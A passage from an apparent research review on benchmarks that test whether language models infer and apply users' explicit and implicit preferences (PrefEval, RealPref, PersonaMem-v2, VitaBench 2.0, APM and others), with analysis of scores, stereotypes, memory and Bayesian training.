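Scores also depend on where the preference appears. In a fixed conversation of 100 turns, the two Claude 3 models followed a preference less often when it came around the middle than when it came near the beginning or end. When the user also stated preferences on unrelated topics, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the original preference more often, even though it already had a reminder. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the additional preferences drew the model's attention to preferences in general.

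### PrefEval scores from 2026

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on all three forms. The model scored 55% on explicit statements, 39% on choices and 40% on persona-driven dialogues, so newer models can still show a clear gap.

Ong and colleagues then trained the model without giving it the users' true preferences. The model wrote several answers to each query, and a frozen copy of it searched the conversation for evidence that favoured one answer over another. The best-supported answer earned a reward. The average score over the three forms rose from 45% to 75%, a much larger gain than on the paper's tests of humour, emotion and intent. They suggest this is partly because the relevant evidence is often explicit in PrefEval conversations.

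Many other recent scores reported as PrefEval come from altered versions of the test. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) uses only multiple-choice questions, with 50 unrelated turns. *PGMem* (2026) joins many users' preference sessions into one long conversation, so a system also has to tell the users apart.

*REAR* (2026) scores different forms of disclosure in different ways, which can reverse their apparent order of difficulty. A program scored the choice items by extracting the selected answer, while a model judge graded written replies for explicit preferences and the remaining implicit form. In one condition, where the system generates several answers and keeps the best, the scores were 79% on choices, 73% on explicit preferences and 17% on the remaining implicit form. We can't tell from these scores whether choices are easier to interpret than plain statements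 or just easier to score well on in this test.

### From direct statements to shared experiences

RealPref, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, has 100 invented users with ten preferences each. One user's preference illustrates the four forms of expression described in the first section. She avoids routine gym workouts because she finds them monotonous, and would rather dance at community events. In the direct statement, she says so. In the contextualized mention, she first asks for cheap weekend ideas and then states the preference. In the stylistic expression, she remarks that the mere thought of a daily treadmill "puts me to sleep." In the experience feedback, she asks how to stick with a fitness routine, and in a later session reports that a flash-mob dance was more fun than any gym visit.

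The model then answers an open question, such as how the user could stay active in her free time. Claude Sonnet 4 rates the reply from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, alignment with it, and general quality. In a sample of 100 items, its ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings.

The awareness scale is biased toward replies that mention the user's preference, because only those can score above 1. An assistant that tactfully suggested a salsa night without explaining why would look unaware. The alignment scale partly corrects for this because it rates the advice itself.

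Guo and colleagues tested seven models zero-shot with a history of about 37,000 tokens. Scores generally fell as the expression became less explicit, but the statistical tests show different patterns for different models:

- GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored highest on direct statements, lower on contextualized mentions, and lower again on the two implicit forms. They showed no significant difference between stylistic expression and experience feedback.
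- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on direct statements than on anything else, with no significant differences among the other three forms.
- Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B showed no significant differences between any of the forms.

The GPT-5 results help separate the two possible causes from the first section, indirect wording and evidence scattered over several sessions. Indirect wording probably accounts for most of the drop in these two models, because experience feedback, the only form with scattered evidence, was not significantly harder than stylistic expression. However, the evidence was not very scattered, as each preference took only two or three sessions to emerge.

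Guo and colleagues think Llama and Qwen showed no difference because they rarely used preferences in free answers at all, which would be the same floor effect as in PrefEval's zero-shot tests. The result doesn't show that these models understand hints as well as statements. A smaller experiment of theirs supports this explanation. When they gave Qwen3-235B the five most relevant earlier turns, it used preferences, and its average awareness score varied with how users had expressed them, from 4.45 for direct statements to 3.89 for stylistic expression and 3.70 for experience feedback.

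The same experiment tested Mem0, a memory system that extracts and stores important information from conversations. With Mem0, the scores were 4.48, 4.22 and 4.29, so most of the gap disappeared. GPT-5 mini processed the memories, and it may have done the difficult inference during storage, turning hints into plain notes before Qwen saw them.

RealPref also tests the effect of distance separately from that of total length. Two of its settings both contain 142,000 tokens, but one spreads the unrelated conversations throughout the history and the other puts most of them just before the query. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did significantly worse in the second setting. For these two models, a reminder helped about as much as retrieval at 142,000 tokens, but retrieval worked best at 247,000. For Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, retrieval was already the best at 142,000.

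### How implicit are the implicit dialogues?

Guo and colleagues object that PrefEval's implicit dialogues still contain stated preferences. In their view, users in the choice-based dialogues pick an option and explain why, and users in the persona-driven dialogues reveal the preference during a longer discussion.

The librarian's remark makes the objection to the persona-driven form hard to dispute. RealPref classes an almost identical form, the contextualized mention, as explicit. The lower scores on the persona-driven form therefore mainly reflect how well a model notices a statement made in the middle of another topic.

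The choice-based dialogues vary more in how directly users state their preferences. The peanut example from the first section contains an outright statement. In another dialogue, the user says that the rejected restaurants seem "too spicy for my taste", and in a third, the user says that documentaries are not interesting. But the user who picks the only game without pixel art and the user who picks the salad bar never say why.

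Even then, the assistant can reveal the reason for the user's choice. Under the instructions for these dialogues, it should acknowledge the choice without restating the preference. It does so in the pixel-art example, where it only calls the game an excellent choice, but in the gluten example it calls the salad bar "a great gluten-free choice." The user has never mentioned gluten and could have picked the salad bar to eat something light. The assistant's reply removes most of that doubt for any model that reads the conversation later.

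The lists of options also make the preference easier to infer. The assistant describes each of the three rejected games as having pixel art, so the common factor is easy to see. Real recommendations differ in many ways at once, so a choice between them can be ambiguous, as in the earlier example of the expensive JetBlue flight.

A training experiment suggests that the two implicit forms call for different abilities. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on good replies to explicit statements only, then tested it zero-shot on implicit forms, with five unrelated turns between the preference and the query. On restaurant queries, accuracy rose from 2% to 55% for persona-driven dialogues, but only from 4% to 14% for choices. On hotel queries, it rose from 15% to 74% for persona-driven dialogues and from 11% to 52% for choices. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training also made the model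 better at inferring preferences. A simpler explanation for the persona-driven results is that those dialogues contain a statement, and the model had just learned to act on statements.

The forms can also differ in how strong a preference they express. The original gluten preference rules out restaurants that serve any food with gluten, while the librarian is happy with a café that has a gluten-free snack. A trattoria in Rome that serves gluten-free pasta alongside regular pasta would suit the librarian but break the original rule. A model can therefore infer the librarian's preference correctly and still give an answer that conflicts with the recorded one.

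RealPref's examples also contain such leaks. The instructions for stylistic expression ban words like "prefer" and "dislike," but the gym user says "I'd rather" dance than count repetitions in front of a mirror, which means the same thing. In the experience feedback, she at first says only that she gets bored easily. The assistant then suggests that she may find traditional routines "monotonous," the word used in the preference that the model should infer. RealPref's implicit dialogues are more indirect than PrefEval's overall, but neither benchmark's labels guarantee that a model must infer the preference from behaviour alone.

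### Multiple-choice and open answers

Both benchmarks also have a multiple-choice version, in which one of four options fits the preference, and scores are much higher on it. With an explicit statement ten turns back and no reminder, the six models in PrefEval picked the right option 42% to 74% of the time, compared with 10% to 17% when they wrote their own answers. Guessing would give 25%. Scores are higher partly because asking which option matches the user's preference also reminds the model to consider it.

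Multiple-choice questions can also be answered without knowing anything about the user. In RealPref's question for the gym user, the options are local dance events, group classes at a gym several nights a week, a structured home programme and a weightlifting schedule. Three of these are routines, so the dance events stand out. Guo and colleagues call this an "odd one out" problem and consider it unavoidable for dislikes, because all the wrong options have to share the thing the user dislikes. PrefEval's questions likewise have one option that fits the preference and three that violate it.

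Guo and colleagues measured the problem by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the questions without the conversations. It still chose correctly 56% of the time. They also turned each question into a true-or-false version, which asks only whether one option would suit the user. Without the conversation, the model scored 55% on these, close to the 50% expected from guessing. True-or-false questions are therefore a better test of whether the model used the conversation, although they don't show whether it would bring up the preference unprompted.

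Zhao and colleagues defend multiple choice as an easier substitute for open answers because scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.73. One score therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The comparison covered six models, five methods and 12 conversation lengths, and much of the correlation may arise because reminders and short conversations raise both scores. The correlation does not show that the gap between explicit and implicit disclosure would be the same with multiple choice, and *REAR*'s mixed results are a reason to doubt it.

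### Can models understand the hints?

The most direct evidence comes from a data-quality check by Guo and colleagues. They showed human testers and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only the part of the conversation that expresses the preference, followed immediately by the question. On multiple-choice questions, the human testers answered 98% correctly for stylistic expression and 96% for experience feedback, and Gemini scored almost the same. On true-or-false questions, where guessing helps little, Gemini scored 97% and 95%.

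Yet the same model did significantly worse on these two forms than on direct statements when it had to write open answers after a long conversation. It could interpret the hints when it was given them directly and the question pointed to them, so the drop in the full test must come mostly from finding the hints, recognizing them as relevant and using them without a prompt. Each of those steps can still be harder with a hint than with a direct statement, because "puts me to sleep" expresses a preference only indirectly.

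PrefEval suggests a different explanation for its choice-based dialogues. The model may find the relevant passage whether the preference is explicit or implicit, but have more trouble interpreting a choice. The paper compares how much attention Mistral 7B gave each part of the conversation while writing its answer, and reports no obvious difference between the two forms. The comparison rests on four pairs of examples, and attention to a passage is only a rough sign of how a model uses it.

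PrefEval's forms of disclosure also differ in length, number of turns and what the assistant says. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) isolates the form more cleanly. It starts from one six-month conversation history per user and rewrites only the user's turns that express a preference, along with the assistant's next reply. One version states the preferences clearly, and another conveys them through passing remarks. The test questions stay the same.

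HorizonBench tests models on preferences that change. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but doesn't say so. Each question has five options, and when a preference has changed, one of them matches the old preference. The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly. All 25 chose the outdated option more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. This pattern held however explicitly the conversations expressed the preferences.

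Here the difficulty does seem to lie in the inference. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, which rules out distance as the main cause. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. The inference is also much less certain than in RealPref, where the hints are about the preference itself. Someone who becomes a chief executive, for example, might still enjoy Socratic discussion. Li and colleagues ran a study of 160 people to make HorizonBench realistic, and only 17.5% of planned life events led to the kind of change they were looking for. Unless later conversations point to a new preference, it is often sensible to guess that the old one still holds.

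### Applying a preference in a new domain

RealPref also tests whether models can extend a preference to a topic the user has never discussed. Each user has three *generalized preferences*, which GPT-4.1 derived from the original ten. For example, one user likes street food and fusion cooking but finds fine dining restrictive, stays in quirky boutique hotels, and experiments with unusual make-up. GPT-4.1 inferred from these tastes that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters and prefers independent films. The test question is a request for a film recommendation.

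With open questions and no reminder, as before, models scored lower on generalized preferences than on the original ones. A reminder helped the five models outside the GPT-5 series so much that they did better on generalized preferences with it than on original preferences without it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but not by enough to do the same. They had already been using the original preferences without a reminder, so they had less to gain.

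These scores depend on whether the "correct" generalization is true of the user, which can't be checked when the user is invented. Guo and colleagues required each generalization to follow from the same underlying reason and stay within related domains, and they checked by hand that it was reasonable. But independent cinema is still a long step from make-up and street food, and many people with adventurous tastes in food enjoy blockbusters. A model that recommends a popular film to this user has failed to match GPT-4.1's guess, but it hasn't necessarily failed the user.

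The same limit applies more widely, since language models wrote the preferences and dialogues in both benchmarks. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, human evaluators found RealPref's preferences and conversations more consistent and plausible than PrefEval's in 69 cases and less so in 13. Guo and colleagues partly attribute this improvement to newer models, but the result does not show that real users hint at their preferences in the same way.

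*JARVIS-Bench* (2026) uses records of the daily lives of 42 real users instead. It tests 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on implicit preferences. Real records avoid the artificial hints, but they make the answers harder to grade. Li and colleagues point out, in defence of HorizonBench's synthetic users, that a real conversation can fit several preferences without showing which one the user had.

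## What can be inferred from hints scattered over many conversations?

People mostly use chatbots to get things done, and few begin by describing their tastes. A user who wants help polishing an email to a restaurant may reveal that they don't eat meat, and one who asks for a translation of a letter to their landlord may mention a dog. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built around such hints. The paper cites a September 2025 OpenAI report on ChatGPT use as evidence that most users still treat language models as tools.

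A single conversation rarely reveals much. Guo and colleagues compared RealPref with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The WildChat conversations average about 2.5 turns, and in most of them the user makes one request and leaves. About 41% have more than one turn, and only 3.7% have more than ten. These figures don't measure how often a request contains a clue to a preference, or how many conversations the same person has.

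An assistant has to infer a preference by combining weak evidence from many conversations about other subjects. This is harder than the multi-session form in RealPref, where two or three sessions deal with the same subject as the preference. What the user writes may also not be about them, since they could be editing a colleague's email or testing the chatbot with an invented example.

### PersonaMem-v2

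Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn 1,000 short character sketches into detailed personas with more than 20,000 preferences in total. For each preference, GPT-5 wrote a conversation of two to six turns, usually about an everyday task such as a social media post, a translation or a medical question. The preference shows only in the material the user brings. One user's conversations total 32,000 tokens. A 128,000-token version adds conversations about debugging code and solving mathematical problems, which are unrelated to the preferences.

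The user then makes a new request, and the model either picks one of four replies or writes its own. All four replies are sensible, but only one suits this user. GPT-5 also filtered the questions, combining several verdicts at each stage. It rejected any question that a chatbot could answer without the history, any whose correct option did not reflect the preference, and any in which another option also reflected it. Only about 30% of the questions passed. The first filter guards against the guessing that inflated RealPref's multiple-choice scores.

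The paper's abstract reports 37% to 48% for frontier models, while the body reports 40% to 55% for the GPT-5 variants across both question formats, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two ranges. Guessing would give 25% on multiple choice. All six models were OpenAI models from 2025 or earlier.

### When models fall back on stereotypes

Averaged over the models, accuracy depended strongly on the kind of preference:

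| Kind of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the user's group | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Defies the stereotype | 33.0% |
| Stays the same | 40.1% |
| Changes over time | 35.4% |
| The user's own | 42.1% |
| Someone else's, to be told apart from the user's | 17.5% |

To sort preferences by stereotype, Jiang and colleagues showed the model a preference on its own and had it guess what sort of person would hold it. They then checked whether the guess was close to the real persona or opposed to it.

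The last score is lower than random guessing would give on multiple choice, so the conversations probably led the models to choose a wrong option. For example, if a user asks for help with a message in which a friend raves about sushi, a model may infer that the user loves sushi. Scores for this kind of preference and for changing preferences varied the most, with spreads of 11.7 and 10.5 points.

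Jiang and colleagues interpret the gap between 48.9% and 33.0% as reliance on what is typical of a population rather than on the individual's behaviour. This reliance isn't always a mistake. Suppose 80% of accountants prefer quiet holidays, and an accountant asks an assistant to polish an email about hiring crampons. If an adventurous user is three times as likely to send such an email, Bayes' rule lowers the odds in favour of quiet holidays from 4:1 to 4:3. The assistant should still consider quiet holidays slightly more likely, at 57%. If the user asks about paragliding insurance some months later, and this hint is independent and equally strong, the probability drops to 31%.

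An assistant that guesses the typical preference after one hint may therefore be reasoning correctly, but it should give up the stereotype as contrary evidence builds up. PersonaMem-v2 doesn't measure how strong its hints are, so the gap alone can't show how much of the reliance on stereotypes is excessive.

The filters don't remove this shortcut either. They reject questions that a chatbot can answer with no history, but the history may reveal the user's job or background, and a model can guess a typical preference from that without using the hint. The 41.6% for neutral preferences is probably the best measure of how well the models interpreted the hints, since a stereotype should neither help nor hurt there.

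### Training a small model to interpret hints

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). Both use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards for good ones. The researchers chose each user's preferences, so they can check whether an answer fits, even though questions of personal taste normally have no right answer to look up.

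In the first remedy, the model reads the entire history of 32,000 tokens. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns from example answers for 300 steps.
2. It then answers each training question eight times. A method called GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the average of the eight, and makes the better answers more likely in future.

For example, if three of the eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.375. The correct answers are then 0.625 above the average and the wrong ones 0.375 below it. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

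The 18,000 training questions came from different personas than the test questions. Four fifths of the training questions were multiple choice, where a program can check the answer, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged answers to the rest. The trained model scored 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on open questions, compared with 45.6% and 46.2% for GPT-5-Chat.

A model trained only on multiple-choice questions did 13.1 points worse on open questions than a model trained on both kinds. One trained only on open questions did 18.2 points worse than the mixed model on multiple choice and 3.7 points worse even on open questions. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the judges' verdicts are too unstable to train on alone.

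### A memory of 2,000 tokens

In the second remedy, the model never sees the whole history at once. It reads one chunk of up to 5,000 tokens at a time and rewrites a short note about the user after each chunk:

*M*ᵢ = *f*(*C*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *C*ᵢ is the current chunk, *M*ᵢ₋₁ is the note so far, *M*ᵢ is the new note, and *f* is the language model. The note can't exceed 2,048 tokens. After eight updates, the same model answers the user's question from the final note alone. The reward for that answer counts for all eight updates, so the model learns to keep what proves useful later.

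The model has to choose what to keep before the user asks a question. In one example, the model's note records that the user enjoys river walks and photography in shaded parks in spring, but avoids grassy or flower-heavy places because of a mild pollen allergy. A note like this can connect a remark about sneezing with a later request for a picnic spot. The user can also read and correct the note because it is in plain language.

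This version scored 55.2% on multiple choice and 60.7% on open questions, slightly better than the version that read everything. Jiang and colleagues point out that the final answer needs 16 times fewer input tokens, 2,000 instead of 32,000. However, to write the note, the model reads all 32,000 tokens once and rereads the growing note at each update, which adds up to 14,000 more. For a single question, this uses more tokens than reading the history directly. It uses fewer from the second question on, and the saving grows with each further question.

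Both models were trained on questions that GPT-5 wrote and filtered in the same way as the test questions, so part of their lead over GPT-5-Chat may come from familiarity with the dataset. There is some evidence that this memory also does well on other tests. *AutoPersona* (2026), a later system for personalizing long tasks, used it as a baseline on two tests of agents, and the memory was the best of the older methods on both.

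*Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compresses the history much further, into 16 vectors that the model receives in place of text. For each new request, the system links and combines the earlier exchanges that share concepts with the request, so that several weak clues can add up. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 72% on PrefEval and the original PersonaMem, 11 points above the strongest alternative. But users can't read or correct the memory, because it is stored as vectors.

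### Agents that use long histories

Misjudging a user's taste matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent may order the wrong dinner rather than just suggest it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use 66 tools to arrange deliveries, visits to local businesses and travel. The benchmark has 56 invented users with over 2,000 preferences, and each user has a series of at least ten tasks. Between tasks, the agent receives new conversations and records of what the user has browsed, ordered, reviewed and searched for. Some of these records reflect a preference, while others are irrelevant or misleading. Preferences also appear, disappear and change over the series.

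Agents worked under three conditions. They either saw the full history, kept a note that they updated themselves, or relied on retrieval. Each agent tried every task four times, with GPT-4.1 as both the simulated user and the judge. The table gives the average success rates for some of the models, all with their reasoning mode switched on:

| Model | Full history | Own note | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
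| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, but it succeeded on all four attempts in only 34% of tasks. Chen and colleagues write that most models do worse with a memory than with the full history. Their results support this for retrieval, where 17 of the 27 model configurations did worse, but 14 of the 27 did better with notes they had written themselves. The six that scored highest with the full history all did worse with notes, probably because they could already find what they needed and the notes left some of it out. Weaker models seem to have benefited more from having less to read.

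To find out why agents failed, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 classify the errors of two DeepSeek models. Most errors involved users' preferences rather than tool use. The agents often chose a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user.

*AutoPersona* reports later results on this benchmark. It met 78.4% of the individual success criteria but met all of a task's criteria in only 42.5% of tasks. The memory from PersonaMem-v2 scored about 11 points lower on both measures.

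### Is reasoning the bottleneck?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models fail at implicit personalization because of weak reasoning rather than long histories. They note that GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which are strong at reasoning, were among the best models on their benchmark, and that cutting the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens did not significantly improve results.

The second result is weaker evidence than it appears. The removed text was about code and mathematics, which a model can easily tell apart from an email about dinner plans. The remaining 32,000 tokens still contained all of the user's other conversations, among which a model could overlook the relevant one. A stricter test would give the model only the conversation with the hint. On HorizonBench, removing the other conversations did not help two of the newest models, which supports the claim. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite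 understood RealPref's hints almost perfectly in isolation.

Other studies found mixed effects of history length. Ke and colleagues gave two small models full histories from the original PersonaMem, which focuses on explicit preferences. When the histories grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 34% to 25%, but Gemma3-4B's rose from 21% to 25%. In VitaBench 2.0, success rates generally fell from each user's first task to the tenth. The history grows across these tasks, but preferences also change, so length may not be the only cause.

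VitaBench 2.0 is a better test of whether reasoning helps, because it compares the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. With the full history, reasoning raised the scores of five of the seven models by 2 to 6 points, but lowered GLM-5.1's by 3 and Kimi-K2.6's by 9. With notes, it helped four models and hurt three. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably improve performance, although it might still help on PersonaMem-v2, where models only have to answer a question.

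Chen and colleagues also gave agents the user's true preferences, so they didn't have to infer them. The average success rate rose from 46.0% to 51.2% for the Claude models and from 44.1% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek models. Nearly half of the attempts still failed, so acting on a known preference is at least as big a problem for agents as inferring it.

*APeB* (2026) points in a similar direction. In this test, models choose among candidate items based on a user's past activity. Extending the history from 60 to 240 records did not help. When GPT-5.2 first turned the history into a list of stated preferences, its own score hardly changed (25.4% before, 25.3% after), and two other models gained less than 2 points. The scores don't show whether the lists were wrong or the models had trouble applying them.

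The most recent evidence comes from *JARVIS-Bench*, which tested newer models on real people's preferences. Participants logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and models had to predict the answers. From the full log, the best of the 54 models got 55.0% right. The best score was 73.2% when models also received a description of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in inferring preferences from behaviour, as Jiang and colleagues maintain, but over a quarter of the answers were still wrong even with the summary. About half of the events in the logs are synthetic, and some of these contain planted clues.

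### A test in which stereotypes don't help

*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed so that existing stereotypes are useless. It covers the style of answers, such as how persuasive or elaborate they are. A model might assume that people who write enthusiastically also enjoy enthusiastic answers, and a model judge that shares this assumption would reward it. Judges can also mistake good writing for personalization. When Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user, a judge's personalization rating more than doubled.

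In APM, chance decides which users like which style. Each user's messages show some trait, such as enthusiasm or its opposite. A hidden table **C**, redrawn for every run, connects these traits to preferences about answers:

**p** = **C** **a**

The vector **a** describes how the user writes, and **p** describes which qualities they want in an answer. In one run, enthusiastic writers might want persuasive answers, and in the next they might want the opposite. The reward for an answer *y* is

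*r* = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ × *J*ⱼ(*y*),

where *J*ⱼ(*y*) is the judge's score for quality *j*, such as persuasiveness.

Spohn and colleagues prove that a model which ignores the user has an expected reward of zero, however biased the judge is. The entries of **C** average zero and don't depend on the answer. If the judge gives every answer 8 for persuasiveness, the 8 points count in favour of the answer in half the runs and against it in the other half, and cancel out. A positive average reward must therefore come from information about the user.

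The most successful method was a small classifier that reads a user's messages, predicts which quality matters most to them, and adds an instruction such as "be persuasive". With Qwen-3.5-27B, 1.79 users got an answer that scored better than an ordinary one for every user who got an answer that scored worse. Retrieving examples or summaries from similar users achieved ratios of only about 1.17, while an instruction based on the true preference achieved 2.88. The classifier's ratio rose from 1.52 with one message per user to 2.21 with four.

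This shows that models can learn preferences without relying on familiar stereotypes, but they still need feedback from other users. The classifier learned the hidden table from simulated feedback by up to 4,000 training users. With 500 users, the ratio dropped to 1.23. A new user's messages show only how that user writes, so the system can't infer a liking for persuasive answers from them unless it already knows the table. APM therefore tests how well a system learns a new pattern in a population and applies it to an individual. It doesn't test whether a system can discover a taste that nobody else with the same trait shares.

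### From personality to unstated preferences

Personality may also link what users reveal to what they don't. *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from PrefEval's) introduces PACIFIC, a dataset built to test this. Its 1,200 preferences cover 20 topics, and each is labelled for one of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Under this scheme, a traveller low in neuroticism prefers an efficient 45-minute layover, while one high in neuroticism prefers a safe three-hour one.

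The model, Gemma-3-4B, answered 200 four-option questions. It never saw a preference that directly revealed the answer, so it had to predict an unstated preference from the ones it did see.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No preferences | 25.75% |
| Five preferences reflecting mixed traits | 29.25% |
| Five preferences reflecting the trait behind the question | 63% |
| The same five and two that reflect other traits | 61.75% |
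| The same five and a reminder to infer the user's personality | 67% |
| The same five, each labelled with its trait | 76% |
| Preferences found by ordinary retrieval | 30.25% |
| Preferences found by retrieval trained to match traits | 43% |

The high scores depend on the researchers telling the system which trait each question is about. A real assistant would have to work out the trait itself, so the 43% is a more realistic estimate. As with PrefEval's persona-driven dialogues, ordinary retrieval hardly helped because it looks for similar topics.

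The design may also make personality look more predictive than it is. A question entered the filtered test set only if its correct option reflected the same trait as the preference and the other options did not clearly do so. Real people are less consistent, and someone who loves experimental cooking may take the same holiday every year. The results show that a small model can use a trait that was built into the answers, but they don't measure how closely real preferences follow personality.

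The model also had trouble recognizing low levels of some traits. From preference statements, it recognized high levels of all five traits 95% to 100% of the time, but low openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness at most 5% of the time. Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute this to training that favours socially desirable descriptions. Yet the model could evidently continue a pattern of preferences without being able to name the trait behind it. Given five matching preferences without labels, it answered 80% of questions correctly for users low in openness and 47.5% for those high in it. For conscientiousness, the figures were 95% and 42.5%. These scores seem to contradict the researchers' argument that the bias leads to worse recommendations.

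An assistant may therefore do better to keep the evidence itself than to summarize it as a description of the user's character. *JARVIS-Bench* supports this with results from real users, where records of what people did improved predictions substantially more than descriptions of who they were.

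## How well can preferences be learned from choices and reactions?

Records of people's actions help an assistant only if it can work out which preference those actions have in common. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* by having models recommend flights to simulated users who never described their tastes and only revealed which flight they wanted.

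### Five rounds of flights

The task is a simplified version of the booking game that Lin and colleagues used. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then says which flight they prefer.

Each simulated user has four hidden weights, one for each feature of a flight. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights and 0 means that price doesn't matter. The user multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and always chooses the flight with the highest total. There are 625 possible combinations of weights, or 624 without the user who is indifferent to everything.

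Qiu and colleagues wrote a program called the Bayesian Assistant as a benchmark. It starts by giving all 624 users the same probability and applies Bayes' rule after every round. Because these users never make mistakes, a choice has likelihood 1 for users who would have made it and 0 for everyone else, so each update eliminates everyone else. The program then recommends the flight that scores highest under the average weights of the remaining users.

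Suppose a user chooses a four-hour non-stop flight for $750 over a seven-hour flight for $370 and a ten-hour flight for $100. The user must care about something besides a low price. But as with the expensive JetBlue flight, we can't tell which feature led them to choose it, because the fastest flight also has the fewest stops.

After each round, the researchers measured accuracy on 100 new sets of three flights:

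| Who recommends | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would score 33%. Five of the eight models tested improved by three points or less after the first round, although Llama 3 70B improved by 13. The human participants, who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users, improved more than most models but also scored far below the Bayesian Assistant. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, an account of the same research, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

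Gemma 2 9B did not improve with more evidence, even after 30 rounds, or when asked to think step by step. Its accuracy stayed at 38% even when the researchers told it in words what the Bayesian Assistant had concluded about the user. Accuracy rose to 48% when the model only had to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5 and a program picked the flight from those ratings. It rose to 62% when the prompt also included the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions. The model therefore had trouble both inferring the user's preferences and applying them to new flights.

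All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better at this kind of reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models on tasks such as a game of Twenty Questions. The models could not reliably compute even simple posteriors with their reasoning modes off, but their probabilities came much closer to the correct ones with reasoning on. In *BayesBench* (2026), larger models grew more confident about a film viewer's type as ratings accumulated, even with the films' titles and genres hidden. Smaller models adapted too little, while larger ones sometimes overreacted to one-sided evidence.

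A language model doesn't have to do the updating itself, though. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), the language model only supplies prior estimates, such as how much a user would pay for a feature. A conventional statistical model then updates these estimates using the user's choices. Having the language model predict choices directly from past ones was never significantly better than this method, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

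### Why educated guesses make better training data

Qiu and colleagues also tried to train three small models to do this updating, using ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 users. In one version of the training data, called oracle teaching, the assistant always recommends the flight the user wants. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, it recommends whatever the Bayesian Assistant would, which is often wrong in the early rounds.

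The data with the mistakes produced better models:

| Accuracy after five rounds | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A likely reason is that the correct answer often can't be worked out from the conversation. In the first round, the assistant knows nothing about the user, yet oracle teaching trains the model to name the flight that user wants. Two users who have made identical choices so far may also want different flights next, which gives the model contradictory answers to the same problem. The Bayesian Assistant would recommend the same flight to both, because its recommendation depends only on evidence that the model can also see.

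With unlimited data, the contradictions should average out, because the flight that most users with a given history want is usually the best guess. But there are billions of possible sets of three flights and only 6,240 training conversations, so almost no situation occurs twice. A shortage of data may not be the whole explanation, though, because Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more conversations.

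Two experiments with Gemma rule out simpler explanations. Mistakes in training data can sometimes stop a model from memorizing examples, so the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, roughly matching the Bayesian Assistant's error rate. The model trained on these answers reached only 45% accuracy. The Bayesian Assistant may also have passed on a correct prior, since the 624 users were equally common. Giving it a wrong prior lowered the trained model's accuracy from 76% to between 66% and 71%, still higher than with oracle teaching.

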